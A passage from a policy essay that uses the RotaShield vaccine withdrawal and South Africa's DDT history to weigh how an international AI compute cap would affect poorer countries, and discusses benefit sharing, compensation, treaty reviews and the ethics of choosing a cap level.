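The CDC had no power over other countries, and its notice said the decision might not suit places with more rotavirus disease. No treaty or foreign law stopped Ghana or India from using RotaShield, but they never got it, partly because Wyeth stopped making it. The European Union licensed the vaccine in May 1999 and cancelled the licence in January 2001 after Wyeth gave it up, according to the EU's medicines regulator, EMA.

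Wyeth had charged $38 a dose for the three-dose course in the United States. Drug companies usually recover the cost of developing a vaccine from sales in rich countries, then sell it more cheaply elsewhere. Without American customers, RotaShield had very few buyers who could pay, even though far more children needed it in other countries than in the United States.

At a February 2000 WHO meeting on rotavirus vaccines for developing countries, some health ministers were also reluctant to use RotaShield. Wyeth had run most of its trials in the United States and Finland, so the ministers had little evidence on how the vaccine would work in their own countries. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials in Africa and Asia also feared people would accuse them of letting their countries become a dumping ground for a vaccine Americans had rejected.

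The replacements took years, largely because companies now had to look for a very rare side effect. GlaxoSmithKline and Merck each tested their vaccines on more than 60,000 infants. Mexico approved GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix in July 2004, and the United States licensed Merck's RotaTeq in 2006, seven years after the withdrawal. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) reports that 24 countries had added a rotavirus vaccine to their national programmes by July 2011, but still none of them was a low-income country. In 2013, about 194,000 children died of rotavirus in countries without a vaccine programme and about 21,000 in countries with one, according to *Global rotavirus vaccine introductions and coverage*.

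Bhan and Green write that the failure to use RotaShield in developing countries may have caused millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high. If the vaccine had prevented 60% of 440,000 deaths a year, it would have had to reach every child for nearly eight years to save two million lives. The slow uptake of its successors suggests that RotaShield would have reached the poorest countries late anyway, because of its price and because many clinics there struggle to deliver vaccines. But the withdrawal could have delayed the rollout by about seven years. If vaccination would otherwise have reached half of all children, and annual deaths were between the 440,000 of 2000 and the 215,000 of 2013, a seven-year delay would have caused between 450,000 and 920,000 deaths.

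The wait did produce safer vaccines. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a model covering 135 low- and middle-income countries, estimates that the current ones cause one extra obstruction for every 46,000 children vaccinated, or about 22 per million, compared with 100 per million for RotaShield. In a low-income country, going without RotaShield therefore avoided about 78 obstructions per million children but led to about 2,900 deaths.

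### The argument over a second standard

The bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in 2000 that poorer countries should not have to follow the American decision to withdraw RotaShield. He called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where 1 child in 200 dies of rotavirus, according to VaxReport's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. He calculated that the vaccine would have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths at worst, a tiny number compared with the deaths from the disease. Bhan and Green agree. They accept that the withdrawal was prudent for the United States, but think the duty to prevent harm clearly favoured using the vaccine where rotavirus killed so many.

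There were respectable arguments on the other side. The risk estimate came from American children, and nobody knew whether African or Asian infants would have more obstructions or fewer. An obstruction is also much more dangerous for a child who lives a day's journey from a surgeon. Merck tested its vaccine only where children could get excellent care if something went wrong. As the calculation above shows, the vaccine's benefits would still have outweighed its harms without surgery, but the deaths it caused would have been more visible. A health ministry is plainly responsible if a healthy baby dies from a vaccine it gave, while people seldom blame a ministry for a death from diarrhoea.

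*Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata's reply to Weijer, argued that the choice also depended on cost-effectiveness. A poor country that spent its budget on RotaShield would have less for clean water, or for the cheap rehydration salts that already saved many children. Some Indian doctors opposed trials of the later vaccines in developing countries because families there would not be able to afford the vaccines they had helped to test.

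Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that RotaShield might be much safer if infants completed the course before they were two months old. A WHO safety committee considered this in December 2005 and was not persuaded, according to WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009). Too few American infants had received the vaccine that young to test the idea, and many countries would have found the strict timetable very hard to keep.

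### DDT in South Africa

In KwaZulu-Natal, the South African province with the most malaria, health workers had sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT since 1946. By the 1950s, this had eliminated *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that bites people indoors and spreads malaria very efficiently. In 1996, the province replaced DDT with pyrethroids, newer insecticides that seemed to work as well. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* attributes the change to negative views of DDT in the communities where it was used. Decades of foreign campaigning against DDT may have influenced those views, but no treaty required the switch. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention, which restricts DDT and other long-lasting pollutants, only in 2001.

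Malaria cases then rose, and in the epidemic of 1999–2000 there were seven times as many as in 1994, according to *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group*. It was the country's worst outbreak since the spraying campaigns of the 1950s. *Anopheles funestus* had returned, and it could survive pyrethroids. *Mapping a Quantitative Trait Locus (QTL) conferring pyrethroid resistance* suggests that the resistant mosquitoes probably came from Mozambique. Mozambique had itself replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993, soon had resistant mosquitoes, and returned to DDT in 2005, according to *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2007).

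But the malaria parasite had also become resistant to sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, the drug combination KwaZulu-Natal had used to treat malaria since 1988. In a study in 2000, it cured only 11 of 98 patients. The others could still infect mosquitoes, which then infected more people. So malaria would probably have increased somewhat even if the province had kept using DDT.

The recovery is just as hard to attribute to one cause, because the authorities did several things within a year:

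- **March 2000:** KwaZulu-Natal brought back DDT for traditional houses of mud, reed or wood. Houses with painted or plastered walls, at least 40% of the total in the study area, still got pyrethroids because DDT leaves an ugly residue on them.
- **October 2000:** House spraying began across the border in southern Mozambique.
- **January 2001:** The province switched to a new drug combination, artemether-lumefantrine, which later cured 97 of 98 patients in a study at the same clinic.

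Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*, tracked one clinic and three hospitals in the worst-affected district. Between 2000 and 2001, outpatient malaria cases fell by 85% and malaria deaths by 89%. By 2003, cases had fallen by 99%. Barnes and colleagues say nobody can accurately separate the effects of the new drug from those of the mosquito control.

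On Thailand's north-western border, a similar change of drugs, with no change in mosquito control, reduced infections by 47% in a year. If the new drug did as much in KwaZulu-Natal, 53% of the cases would have remained, and mosquito control would have had to remove nearly three-quarters of those to bring the total down to 15%. This is only a rough indication, because the two places differ in many ways and the two measures probably reinforced each other. It suggests that DDT mattered a great deal, but that a history which leaves out the drugs gives DDT too much credit.

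DDT can also do harm. It persists for years and builds up in people and animals. WHO found that exposure in some sprayed areas was above the level of potential concern, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and the workers who do the spraying. It therefore regards DDT as a last resort. These harms are much harder to count than RotaShield's bowel obstructions, so they are harder to weigh against the deaths prevented. A reasonable health minister could still accept these risks during a malaria epidemic and want to stop using DDT as soon as something else worked.

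The Stockholm Convention's *Annex B* restricts DDT but names disease control as an "acceptable purpose" for making and using it. A country that wants the exemption must notify the convention's secretariat. The public register, *Acceptable Purposes*, includes Ethiopia and India, which cite malaria, and Mauritius, which reported spraying about 1,500 kilograms a year at its port and airport. Madagascar and the Marshall Islands left the register in 2023. An expert group reviews the need for DDT every two years. In November 2022 it concluded that countries relying on DDT might have to continue until they had suitable local alternatives, according to Belarus's Ministry of Natural Resources (2022).

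DDT is a weak example of an international rule that harmed poor countries. South Africa stopped using it before the Stockholm Convention existed and resumed when malaria rose, and the convention then allowed countries to keep using it. Other agreements have protected poorer members with grace periods and funds.

### What carries over to AI

Both cases are famous because a safety decision went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often strict rules hurt poorer countries. RotaShield does show how strict rules can do so unintentionally. The CDC's advisers had to protect American infants, and nobody was responsible for counting the Ghanaian children who would have benefited. An AI cap designed in Washington and Beijing could have the same flaw. It could also affect other countries through the market, as the RotaShield decision did. If American and Chinese companies aren't allowed to train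 a larger model, a hospital in Accra can't buy one, even if Ghana's own law permits it.

The comparison is strongest where AI would provide something that rich countries already have and poorer countries lack. Rotavirus vaccine was worth much more in Ghana than in the United States because American children had hospitals. An AI system that gave reliable medical advice might be worth more in a district without a doctor for the same reason. For income, economists' forecasts suggest the opposite, with AI raising incomes by a larger percentage in rich countries. Children in low-income countries were about 240 times as likely to die of rotavirus as children in rich ones, and no forecast of AI's economic benefits favours poor countries by a ratio close to that.

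The comparison fails on who bears the risk. If Ghana had used RotaShield, some Ghanaian infants would have had bowel obstructions, but no American infant would have been in more danger. If twenty countries had used it, the risk to each vaccinated child would still have been 1 in 10,000. But if twenty governments each allowed a training run with an independent 1% chance of a worldwide catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%, and people in every other country would share it. DDT is in between, because traces of it travel around the world, which is one reason for having a treaty. But a little more DDT on the walls of houses in Ethiopia does so little harm to Norwegians that Norway can easily accept the exemption.

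RotaShield's risk was also easier to measure than AI's. The CDC acted after only fifteen reports, and within a few years experts knew the vaccine's risk to within a factor of about two. Nobody has comparable data for an AI catastrophe, which is a good reason to be stricter with AI than with a vaccine.

The harm from an over-strict AI compute cap would be harder to notice, though. South Africa returned to DDT after four years because its clinics were counting malaria cases and saw them rise. Parashar and colleagues could estimate how many children were dying without a rotavirus vaccine. The losses from a compute cap would stay hypothetical, so it could last much longer than South Africa's ban.

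The harm from many ordinary uses of AI stays local. A diagnostic tool that sometimes misses pneumonia endangers patients at the clinics that use it. Kenyan regulators could sensibly approve a tool that American regulators reject, because the alternative in Kenya may be no diagnosis at all. They would need their own evidence, which the health ministers lacked in 2000. WHO learned from that meeting and asked GlaxoSmithKline to develop Rotarix for rich and poor countries at the same time. The trial in Penda Health's Nairobi clinics is an early example of the same approach for AI.

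## How could the costs of a strict cap be shared?

Two treaties got most of the world to restrict dangerous technologies by offering poorer countries something in return. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave them extra time and paid for new equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Rich countries have kept their promises under the Montreal Protocol much better than those under the NPT. Under a compute cap, money and access to existing models could make up for much of what poorer countries would lose. Giving those countries a higher limit would not be safe, because one dangerous training run anywhere could harm everyone.

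### How the Montreal Protocol paid for cooperation

Companies once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. These gases destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light, so governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut their use. A developing country could put off its cuts for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the restricted chemicals per person a year. Governments later turned the cuts into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and in 2010 for developing ones.

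India and China at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Hundreds of millions of families there had yet to buy a refrigerator, rich countries had released most of the CFCs already in the air, and Western chemical companies controlled much of the technology for making substitutes. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but that would only have postponed the expense, so the two governments held out for money and technology. They had leverage because their 1.9 billion people, at the 0.3 kilograms each that the protocol allowed, could have used 570,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, about half of what the whole world used in 1986.

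In London in June 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. The United States had opposed it until a few weeks earlier. The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if India and China joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, so staying out would have become steadily more expensive.

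The fund pays the extra cost of doing without a banned chemical. If an Indian factory has to replace its machines to fill refrigerators with a different gas, the fund pays for the new machines but not for the rest of the factory. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves the spending. A contested decision needs a majority in both groups, so donors can't outvote recipients.

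Donors have pledged more than $5 billion since 1991. The money now also helps developing countries reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a later group of refrigerants, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026). IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the pledge for 2024–26 was the largest so far, at just under $1 billion. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the next round, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Experts had estimated a need of at least $1.2 billion, according to a record of the July talks from UNEP, the UN's environment programme. If both figures are right, even the best-known success of this kind is getting less than three-fifths of the lowest estimate of what it needs.

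Compensating countries for a compute cap would be harder than compensating them under the Montreal Protocol. Refrigerators that use a different gas keep food just as cold, so the Protocol's Multilateral Fund could make up a country's loss by paying for new machines, and invoices showed how much it owed. A compute cap fund could not buy a substitute for a model that nobody is allowed to train, and it would have no invoice showing the value of a medicine the model might have discovered.

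Bargaining over a compute fund would also be different. Donors paid India and China because they could have undone the treaty, and China has received more from the fund than any other country. A compute fund that followed the same logic would pay India or the United Arab Emirates long before Chad, which has almost no chips and could not threaten the cap.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others give up the right to have any. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

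Many developing countries have complained for decades that export restrictions break the promise in Article IV. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of technology that could also produce material for bombs. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty, giving it better terms than some countries that had.

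The other complaint is about money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pays for most of its inspections from a regular budget to which members must contribute. But its help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology relies mainly on voluntary payments, at around €90 million a year for about 150 countries, which makes it easy to cut. This help can be valuable. In the 1990s, for example, the IAEA helped Zanzibar rid its main island of tsetse flies by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

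The draft by Scher and colleagues would repeat this imbalance, with a guaranteed budget for monitoring but no fund for poorer countries.

The NPT also shows the danger of promising a particular technology. Article V offered members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The idea proved dirty and impractical, and no member benefited. An AI treaty that promised every member an AI tutor, say, could leave countries with something their schools didn't want.

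### What could countries share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most thorough survey of the options. It identifies three motives for sharing. One is to help poorer countries grow faster. Another is to help those countries build and control their own technology. Frontier states may also share to win allies and customers, or to persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

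These motives can conflict. A country that wants control of its own technology will see dependence on American models as a drawback, while an American official might see it as a useful source of influence.

Dennis and colleagues divide what could be shared into AI resources (chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished models, and money earned from AI. They also describe five problems with sharing. It could be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, and it could fail because nobody wants to pay. It could give more people dangerous tools or add competitors who neglect safety. Rivalry between the United States and China could limit what either will give away. A state with frontier AI could also use the benefits to coerce countries that rely on them.

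A cap would reduce some of these problems. Dennis and colleagues worry that diverting chips to poorer countries might slow frontier AI development, but a strict cap would already have stopped it. New competitors would also be less dangerous if nobody could train above the limit.

Coercion would probably get worse, though. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could restrict a technology that trade would otherwise spread, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. Scher and colleagues describe permission to own and make chips as a "positive incentive" to join their agreement. Poorer countries can already buy many of those chips, so the offer could look to them like the return of something the treaty took away.

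### Why a higher limit for poorer countries fails

The remedy closest to the Montreal grace period would be to cap rich countries at 10^24 FLOP and poorer ones at 10^25, or to apply the same cap to poorer countries ten years later. Either option would cost donors nothing and would let poorer countries train some of the larger models if they were able to. But it would also remove most of the protection for which everyone else had given up larger models.

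Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of CFCs in the air. If a country with 2% of world consumption kept using them for ten years, it would do about 2% as much damage as the whole world had been doing. The treaty could even survive cheating. In 2018, scientists sampling the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly.

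The risk from training depends much more on the largest run that anyone completes. Suppose danger begins somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If a single country is allowed to train at 10^25, the others gain little safety from their restraint. Scher and colleagues say that superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the NPT, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built weapons.

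A higher limit would also attract companies from elsewhere. An American developer could rent a data centre in an exempt country and train its next model there. The treaty could reserve the exemption for local developers, but it would then be worthless in most poorer countries, such as Chad, which have no developers able to use it. In a country that does, such as India, it could be dangerous. A ten-year exemption would also be far too long for any country that could use it. Scher and colleagues expected that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in about two years.

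If a cap of 10^25 is safe enough for Kenya, it is also safe enough for other countries, and governments should raise the cap for all of them. A separate limit for some countries makes more sense where the harm stays local or grows gradually, as with the exemption that lets some countries keep using DDT against malaria.

Poorer countries could still have easier terms in other parts of the treaty. A country with a dozen small university clusters could have two years, instead of 120 days, to move them into monitored sites, and the Executive Council could pay for the construction. This would save the universities money and disruption, but it would leave some chips unmonitored for longer. Raising the limit on unmonitored clusters would be riskier, because the permitted 16 H100 chips need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 32 would need only about one.

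### Guaranteed access to existing models

Of the poor country's $100 gain in the previous sections, $80 comes from existing models and $20 from models above the cap. Guaranteed access to permitted models would protect the $80 but can't restore the $20, because that gain requires models the cap forbids.

A guarantee is only useful if people can afford to use it. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which according to Dennis and colleagues is at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, and make up the difference from richer customers or a public subsidy. People in rich countries might then pretend to be in poor ones to get the lower price. Free and downloadable models make AI more affordable, but someone still has to pay for the chips that run them.

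The bigger difficulty is that a company can't guarantee access if its government can order it to stop. To make the promise believable, the owner could deposit a copy of the model's weights in a monitored data centre in another country, which would provide access if the company or its government cut off a member. The copy would be hard to take back, which would be a serious problem if the model later turned out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon. An owner would also worry about theft. Inspectors could reduce both dangers, and a monitored copy is much safer than putting the weights on the internet.

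### Shared computing centres

Countries could also pay together for a regional computing centre, as European governments do for particle physics at CERN. The centre would run existing models and the small training jobs that a strict cap allows. This would help countries that have engineers but few chips.

Such a centre could serve millions of people. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second. If it achieves a fifth of that in practice, it produces about 1,400 tokens a second. A thousand chips would then produce 120 billion tokens a day, enough for 12 million people to use 10,000 each. Because demand has peaks, 4 million people might be more realistic. The chips would cost $31 million at 2025 prices, or roughly $8 for each of those 4 million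 users, not including buildings, staff and electricity.

Chips are probably not the largest obstacle. Donors would also have to pay for power lines, internet connections and training, and a computing centre without them could mainly serve people in the capital. Skilled staff might leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a figure that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still working there in 2022. The host government could favour its own users over those of its neighbours, so the members would need to agree how to divide the computing time.

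Helping poor countries adopt AI could be worth more to them than a strict cap takes away. The gap between Schindler and colleagues' low and high estimates for Sub-Saharan Africa depends mainly on how widely people use AI. On an income of $2,500, that gap is worth $90 a year. If donors helped a country get even a quarter of the way from the low estimate to the high one, its people would gain more than the $20 that the cap costs them. Some poor countries could therefore do better with a strict cap and plenty of help than with neither, though donors could provide the same help without a cap.

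### Licences for medicine and farming

Licensed training comes closest to restoring the $20, because it lets someone build the most valuable models that the cap would otherwise prevent. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow such training for medicine and some other purposes.

Licences alone would mostly help companies that can already train large models, and those companies may prefer to develop drugs for rich patients. Donors would have to create demand for products that poorer countries need. Dennis and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product if someone develops it. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. Manufacturers went on to supply dozens of poorer countries. A similar promise could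 pay for a model that diagnoses tuberculosis or helps to breed cassava, on condition that any member can use the result.

A medical model can also do harm. In 2022, researchers at a small American company reported that they had told their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A company might also call a general model "medical" to get permission for a larger run. Inspectors would therefore have to test what a model can do as well as read its application. Very cautious inspectors might approve only models small enough to need no licence.

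### Money

Cash can in principle make up for any lost income, and people can spend it on electricity or school fees if they need those more than AI, but it can't help someone who has already died waiting for a medicine.

Fully compensating poorer countries could be expensive. About 5.4 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries other than China. If the cap cost each of them $20 a year, full compensation would be $108 billion a year, about half of all official aid in 2024 and several hundred times what the Multilateral Fund has spent in an average year. Each of the 1.4 billion people in high-income countries would have to pay about $77 a year, or 0.15% of an income of $50,000. Rich countries could afford that, but they have often refused smaller sums. The UN asks them to give 0.7% of national income as aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries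 exceeded that in 2023.

Two proposals for sharing AI companies' profits work badly as compensation for a cap, because the stricter the cap, the less likely companies are to make enormous profits. The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, would have companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The other proposal is a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends around the world. A levy on running the largest existing models would be more reliable, because their owners would have little new competition and the levy could take some of the extra profit. But customers would pay part of the levy through higher prices, so poorer countries would need an exemption.

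Donors and recipients would also argue about the amount, since there would be no invoices to check. A flat payment per person would avoid most of these arguments, but it would overpay some countries and underpay others. Officials could also keep the money. Donors could send it directly to people's phones, but some governments would object to foreigners deciding who gets what.

### Scheduled reviews

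Regular reviews limit how long an over-strict cap can last, which helps everyone waiting for better models. They cost very little, but impatient governments could misread the evidence and loosen the cap too much.

How often countries review the cap affects how much they lose if it is too strict. If convincing evidence that a higher cap is safe appears at a random time, countries would wait an average of 18 months to act on it with reviews every three years, or six months with yearly reviews. For a poor country of 50 million people that loses $20 per person each year under the strict cap, yearly reviews would save about $1 billion.

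A review must also have the power to change the rules. The NPT's members meet every five years to assess the treaty, and in 2015 and 2022 they couldn't agree on a final document. The Montreal Protocol works better because its members can adjust the limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change then binds all members.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the NPT, because a single veto on the Executive Council could block any change that a review recommended. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as strong controls on misuse and a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Their list doesn't include evidence that people in poorer countries are dying because of the cap. Such evidence wouldn't make a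 larger model safer, but it should affect how urgently governments look for a safe way to raise the cap.

If the members can't agree, the outcome depends on the default. A single veto could keep a cap in place for decades if raising it requires unanimous agreement, or end the cap if renewing it does. Governments could instead agree in advance on a small increase that takes effect automatically if models at the current limit pass a set of tests, unless a majority objects.

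### What the two draft treaties offer

The benefit-sharing article in Miotti's draft is a single sentence about cooperating in good faith, with no amount, deadline or institution. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that of the NPT and mention preserving access to the benefits of AI, but they didn't include an equivalent of Article IV, the NPT's benefit-sharing article.

| Provision | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
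|---|---|---|
| Promise to spread benefits | One article, in good faith | A phrase in the preamble |
| Existing models above the cap | Banned | Allowed |
| Larger runs for safe purposes | No provision | Possible with approval |
| Buying chips | No provision | Normally allowed between members |
| Money for poorer countries | None | None |
| Review conference | At least once a year | Every three years |

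Poorer countries would probably lose more under Miotti's draft, even though its promise sounds more generous. The draft would ban training, possessing or using any system above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 is well above that level, so the after-school lessons in Nigeria would have to use a weaker model. A poor country could lose much of the $80 as well as the $20, and there would be much less AI left to share.

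Scher and colleagues offer more through the treaty's rules. They also describe pooling resources, as a step towards the full agreement, so that countries can benefit from AI without a complete programme of their own. But the treaty text doesn't require anyone to contribute.

### Why should anyone believe the promise?

All of these remedies except a higher limit depend on frontier states or companies acting later. Poorer countries would accept the cap and the inspections at the start, but ten years later a new American president might see no reason to keep paying. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem. A promise has little credibility if the person making it will later have a reason to break it and nobody to stop them.

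Suppose a cap costs a poor country $20 a head each year for 20 years, and donors promise it $30 a head each year to compensate. If there is a 10% chance each year that the donors stop paying for good, the country can expect only about eight payments, worth $237 a head in total, against a cost of $400. Donors would have to promise about $51 a head each year for the country to expect to break even.

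Past promises suggest that this worry is reasonable. In 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for action on climate change in developing countries, and they met the target two years late. OpenAI, too, once promised its non-profit parent any profit above a cap on investors' returns, but in 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that has built its public services around promised help can end up worse off if the promise is broken than if it had never been made.

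The 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol say that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that doesn't get enough can notify the other members, and they can't start proceedings against it for breaking the limits while they consider its case. Donors who stopped paying would therefore have risked higher CFC emissions.

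Most poorer countries would have no such leverage over a compute cap. Senegal can't respond to a missed payment by training a large model. Leaving the treaty wouldn't help it either, because the larger models it wants would come from American or Chinese companies, which would still be under the cap. India could credibly threaten to train a dangerous model, but that model would endanger India's own people too.

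A few countries could make other kinds of cooperation depend on payment. A treaty that tracks every chip would need help from Malaysia, which assembles chips, and Mexico, which exports AI hardware. They could share records with inspectors only while donors kept paying, although even that would weaken the monitoring that everyone's safety depends on.

Paying in advance is safer for the recipients, because an independent fund could hold the money where no donor could take it back. But if the fund earned 4% a year after inflation, it would need $2.7 trillion to pay out $108 billion annually, and no government is likely to contribute its share before the treaty begins. Donors could more easily provide things that last, such as power lines, trained nurses and deposited copies of existing models. If they did so in the first few years, poorer countries would keep most of the benefit even if the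 payments later stopped.

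## What would make a cap level fair?

If donors stopped paying, poorer countries would have a worse deal, but the cap would be just as strict. A treaty can therefore set a reasonable limit and still divide the burden unfairly. The political philosopher Simon Caney separates these issues for global warming in *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*. His "Just Target Question" is how much warming to allow, and his "Just Burden Question" is who should bear the burden of keeping to that limit. He finds it striking that philosophers have written so little about the target.

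A compute cap raises both questions, and also the procedural question of who chose the cap and who could object to it. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) makes a similar separation for AI in the global South. It proposes separate tests for who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and who gets help to build capacity.

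### Three caps in the two-country example

Suppose the choice is between a low cap with no risk of extinction, a middle cap with a 0.2% risk and a high cap with a 0.4% risk. The low cap costs each person in the poor country $20 of the gain from AI and each person in the rich country $2,500. The middle cap costs them $10 and $1,000 respectively, and the high cap costs them nothing. The poor country has four times as many people, so paying each of them $20 in compensation would cost each person in the rich country $80.

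The table compares each outcome to the low cap without compensation. It uses a curvature of 1 and the values for a year of life given earlier. The figures are roughly percentage changes in a person's yearly income, after allowing for the risk of death.

| Cap | Each rich person | Each poor person | Total for one rich and four poor people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | +1.60 | −0.22 | +0.7 |
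| High | +2.21 | −0.44 | +0.4 |
| Low, with compensation | −0.15 | +0.77 | +2.9 |
| Middle, with compensation | +1.45 | +0.55 | +3.6 |
| High, with compensation | +2.07 | +0.32 | +3.3 |

I invented the risks and chose them so that people would disagree. Without compensation, the rich country does best under the high cap and the poor country under the low one.

### The greatest total welfare

Utilitarians would choose the middle cap, with or without compensation, because it produces the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) summarises the economist John Harsanyi's well-known argument for choosing this way. Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their position in it, with an equal chance of being anyone. He thought they would choose the rules with the highest expected welfare. In the example, such a person would have an 80%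 chance of being poor but would still prefer the middle cap, because the rich country's gain is so much larger than the poor country's loss.

The obvious objection is that nobody is a random person. Without compensation, the middle cap makes four people worse off so that a fifth, who is already 20 times as rich, can gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a starker case, in which someone who minimises expected deaths must expose one person to a 90% chance of being killed rather than a hundred people to a 1% chance each, since 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than one. Many people would think it fairer to spread the danger.

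Utilitarians have a strong reason to want compensation. Paying it under the low cap adds 2.9 to the total, about four times as much as the best change in the cap would add without compensation. But that gain comes from moving money to poorer people, which would do as much good without a cap, so this is really an argument for rich countries to give more aid.

### Priority to the worst off

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a family with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to the suburbs, the healthy child's welfare is 25 and the other's is 9. If they move to the city, where the second child can get treatment, the figures are 20 and 10. Total welfare is higher in the suburbs, but many people would choose the city. Parfit explains this choice with what he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse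 off these people are."

The Priority View differs from wanting equality. A very strict cap would stop the gap between rich and poor countries from growing, while leaving both poorer. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must count the smaller gap as an improvement in one respect. On the Priority View it is no improvement, because what matters is how badly off people are, not how far they are behind others. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is just as hard whether or not anyone is lower down. The view also applies across borders, so a Nigerian farmer's claim doesn't depend on belonging to the same community as an American.

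Without compensation, giving priority to the worst off probably means choosing the low cap. The middle cap brings each person in the poor country another $10, but they would need about $16 to make the extra risk worth taking. The high cap brings them $20, but they would need about $32 to accept it. If wider adoption of AI raised their gain from the middle cap above $16, giving them priority would mean choosing that cap instead.

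"Probably" is necessary because Parfit doesn't say how much priority the worst off should get, and admits people must use their judgement. In the example, the middle cap remains better than the low one unless a loss of welfare to a poor person counts at least 1.8 times as much as an equal loss to a rich person. This weight is on top of the extra value of a dollar to someone poor, which the table already includes. So two people could accept the Priority View and choose different caps.

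With $20 in compensation, the poor country does better under the middle or high cap than under the low cap without compensation. It would do better still under the low cap with the same payment, so giving priority to the worse off supports a higher cap only if rich countries would refuse to pay under the low one. They might well refuse, since they would have less new income to share under the low cap.

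Someone who dies in a catastrophe is worse off than anyone who is merely poor, so perhaps avoiding such deaths should take priority. If the moral value of each person's future is the square root of its welfare, the largest risk the poor country should accept for the middle cap with compensation falls from 0.38% to 0.19%, just below the 0.2% it faces. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy defines the priority view in terms of risk from the start. He defends the principle behind it but concludes that the view itself fails.

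People can also disagree about who the worst off are. Bostrom's argument for speed counts the old and sick among them. On the opposite view, the worst off are those who may die before about 70, because older people have already had a full life. That would give more weight to the young, who have more time to wait, and Bostrom accepts that it would justify a considerably longer delay. He rejects this view because he thinks extra years would be very valuable to old people if they were healthy. For Africa's young population, this disagreement could matter as much as income does.

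### Who should carry the cost?

Climate ethics offers more guidance on dividing the burdens of a cap than on choosing its level. The philosopher Henry Shue sets out three principles in *Global environment and international inequality*. People who have imposed burdens on others without their consent should carry extra burdens afterwards. When everyone has to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Nobody should have less than enough for a decent life while others have far more than enough.

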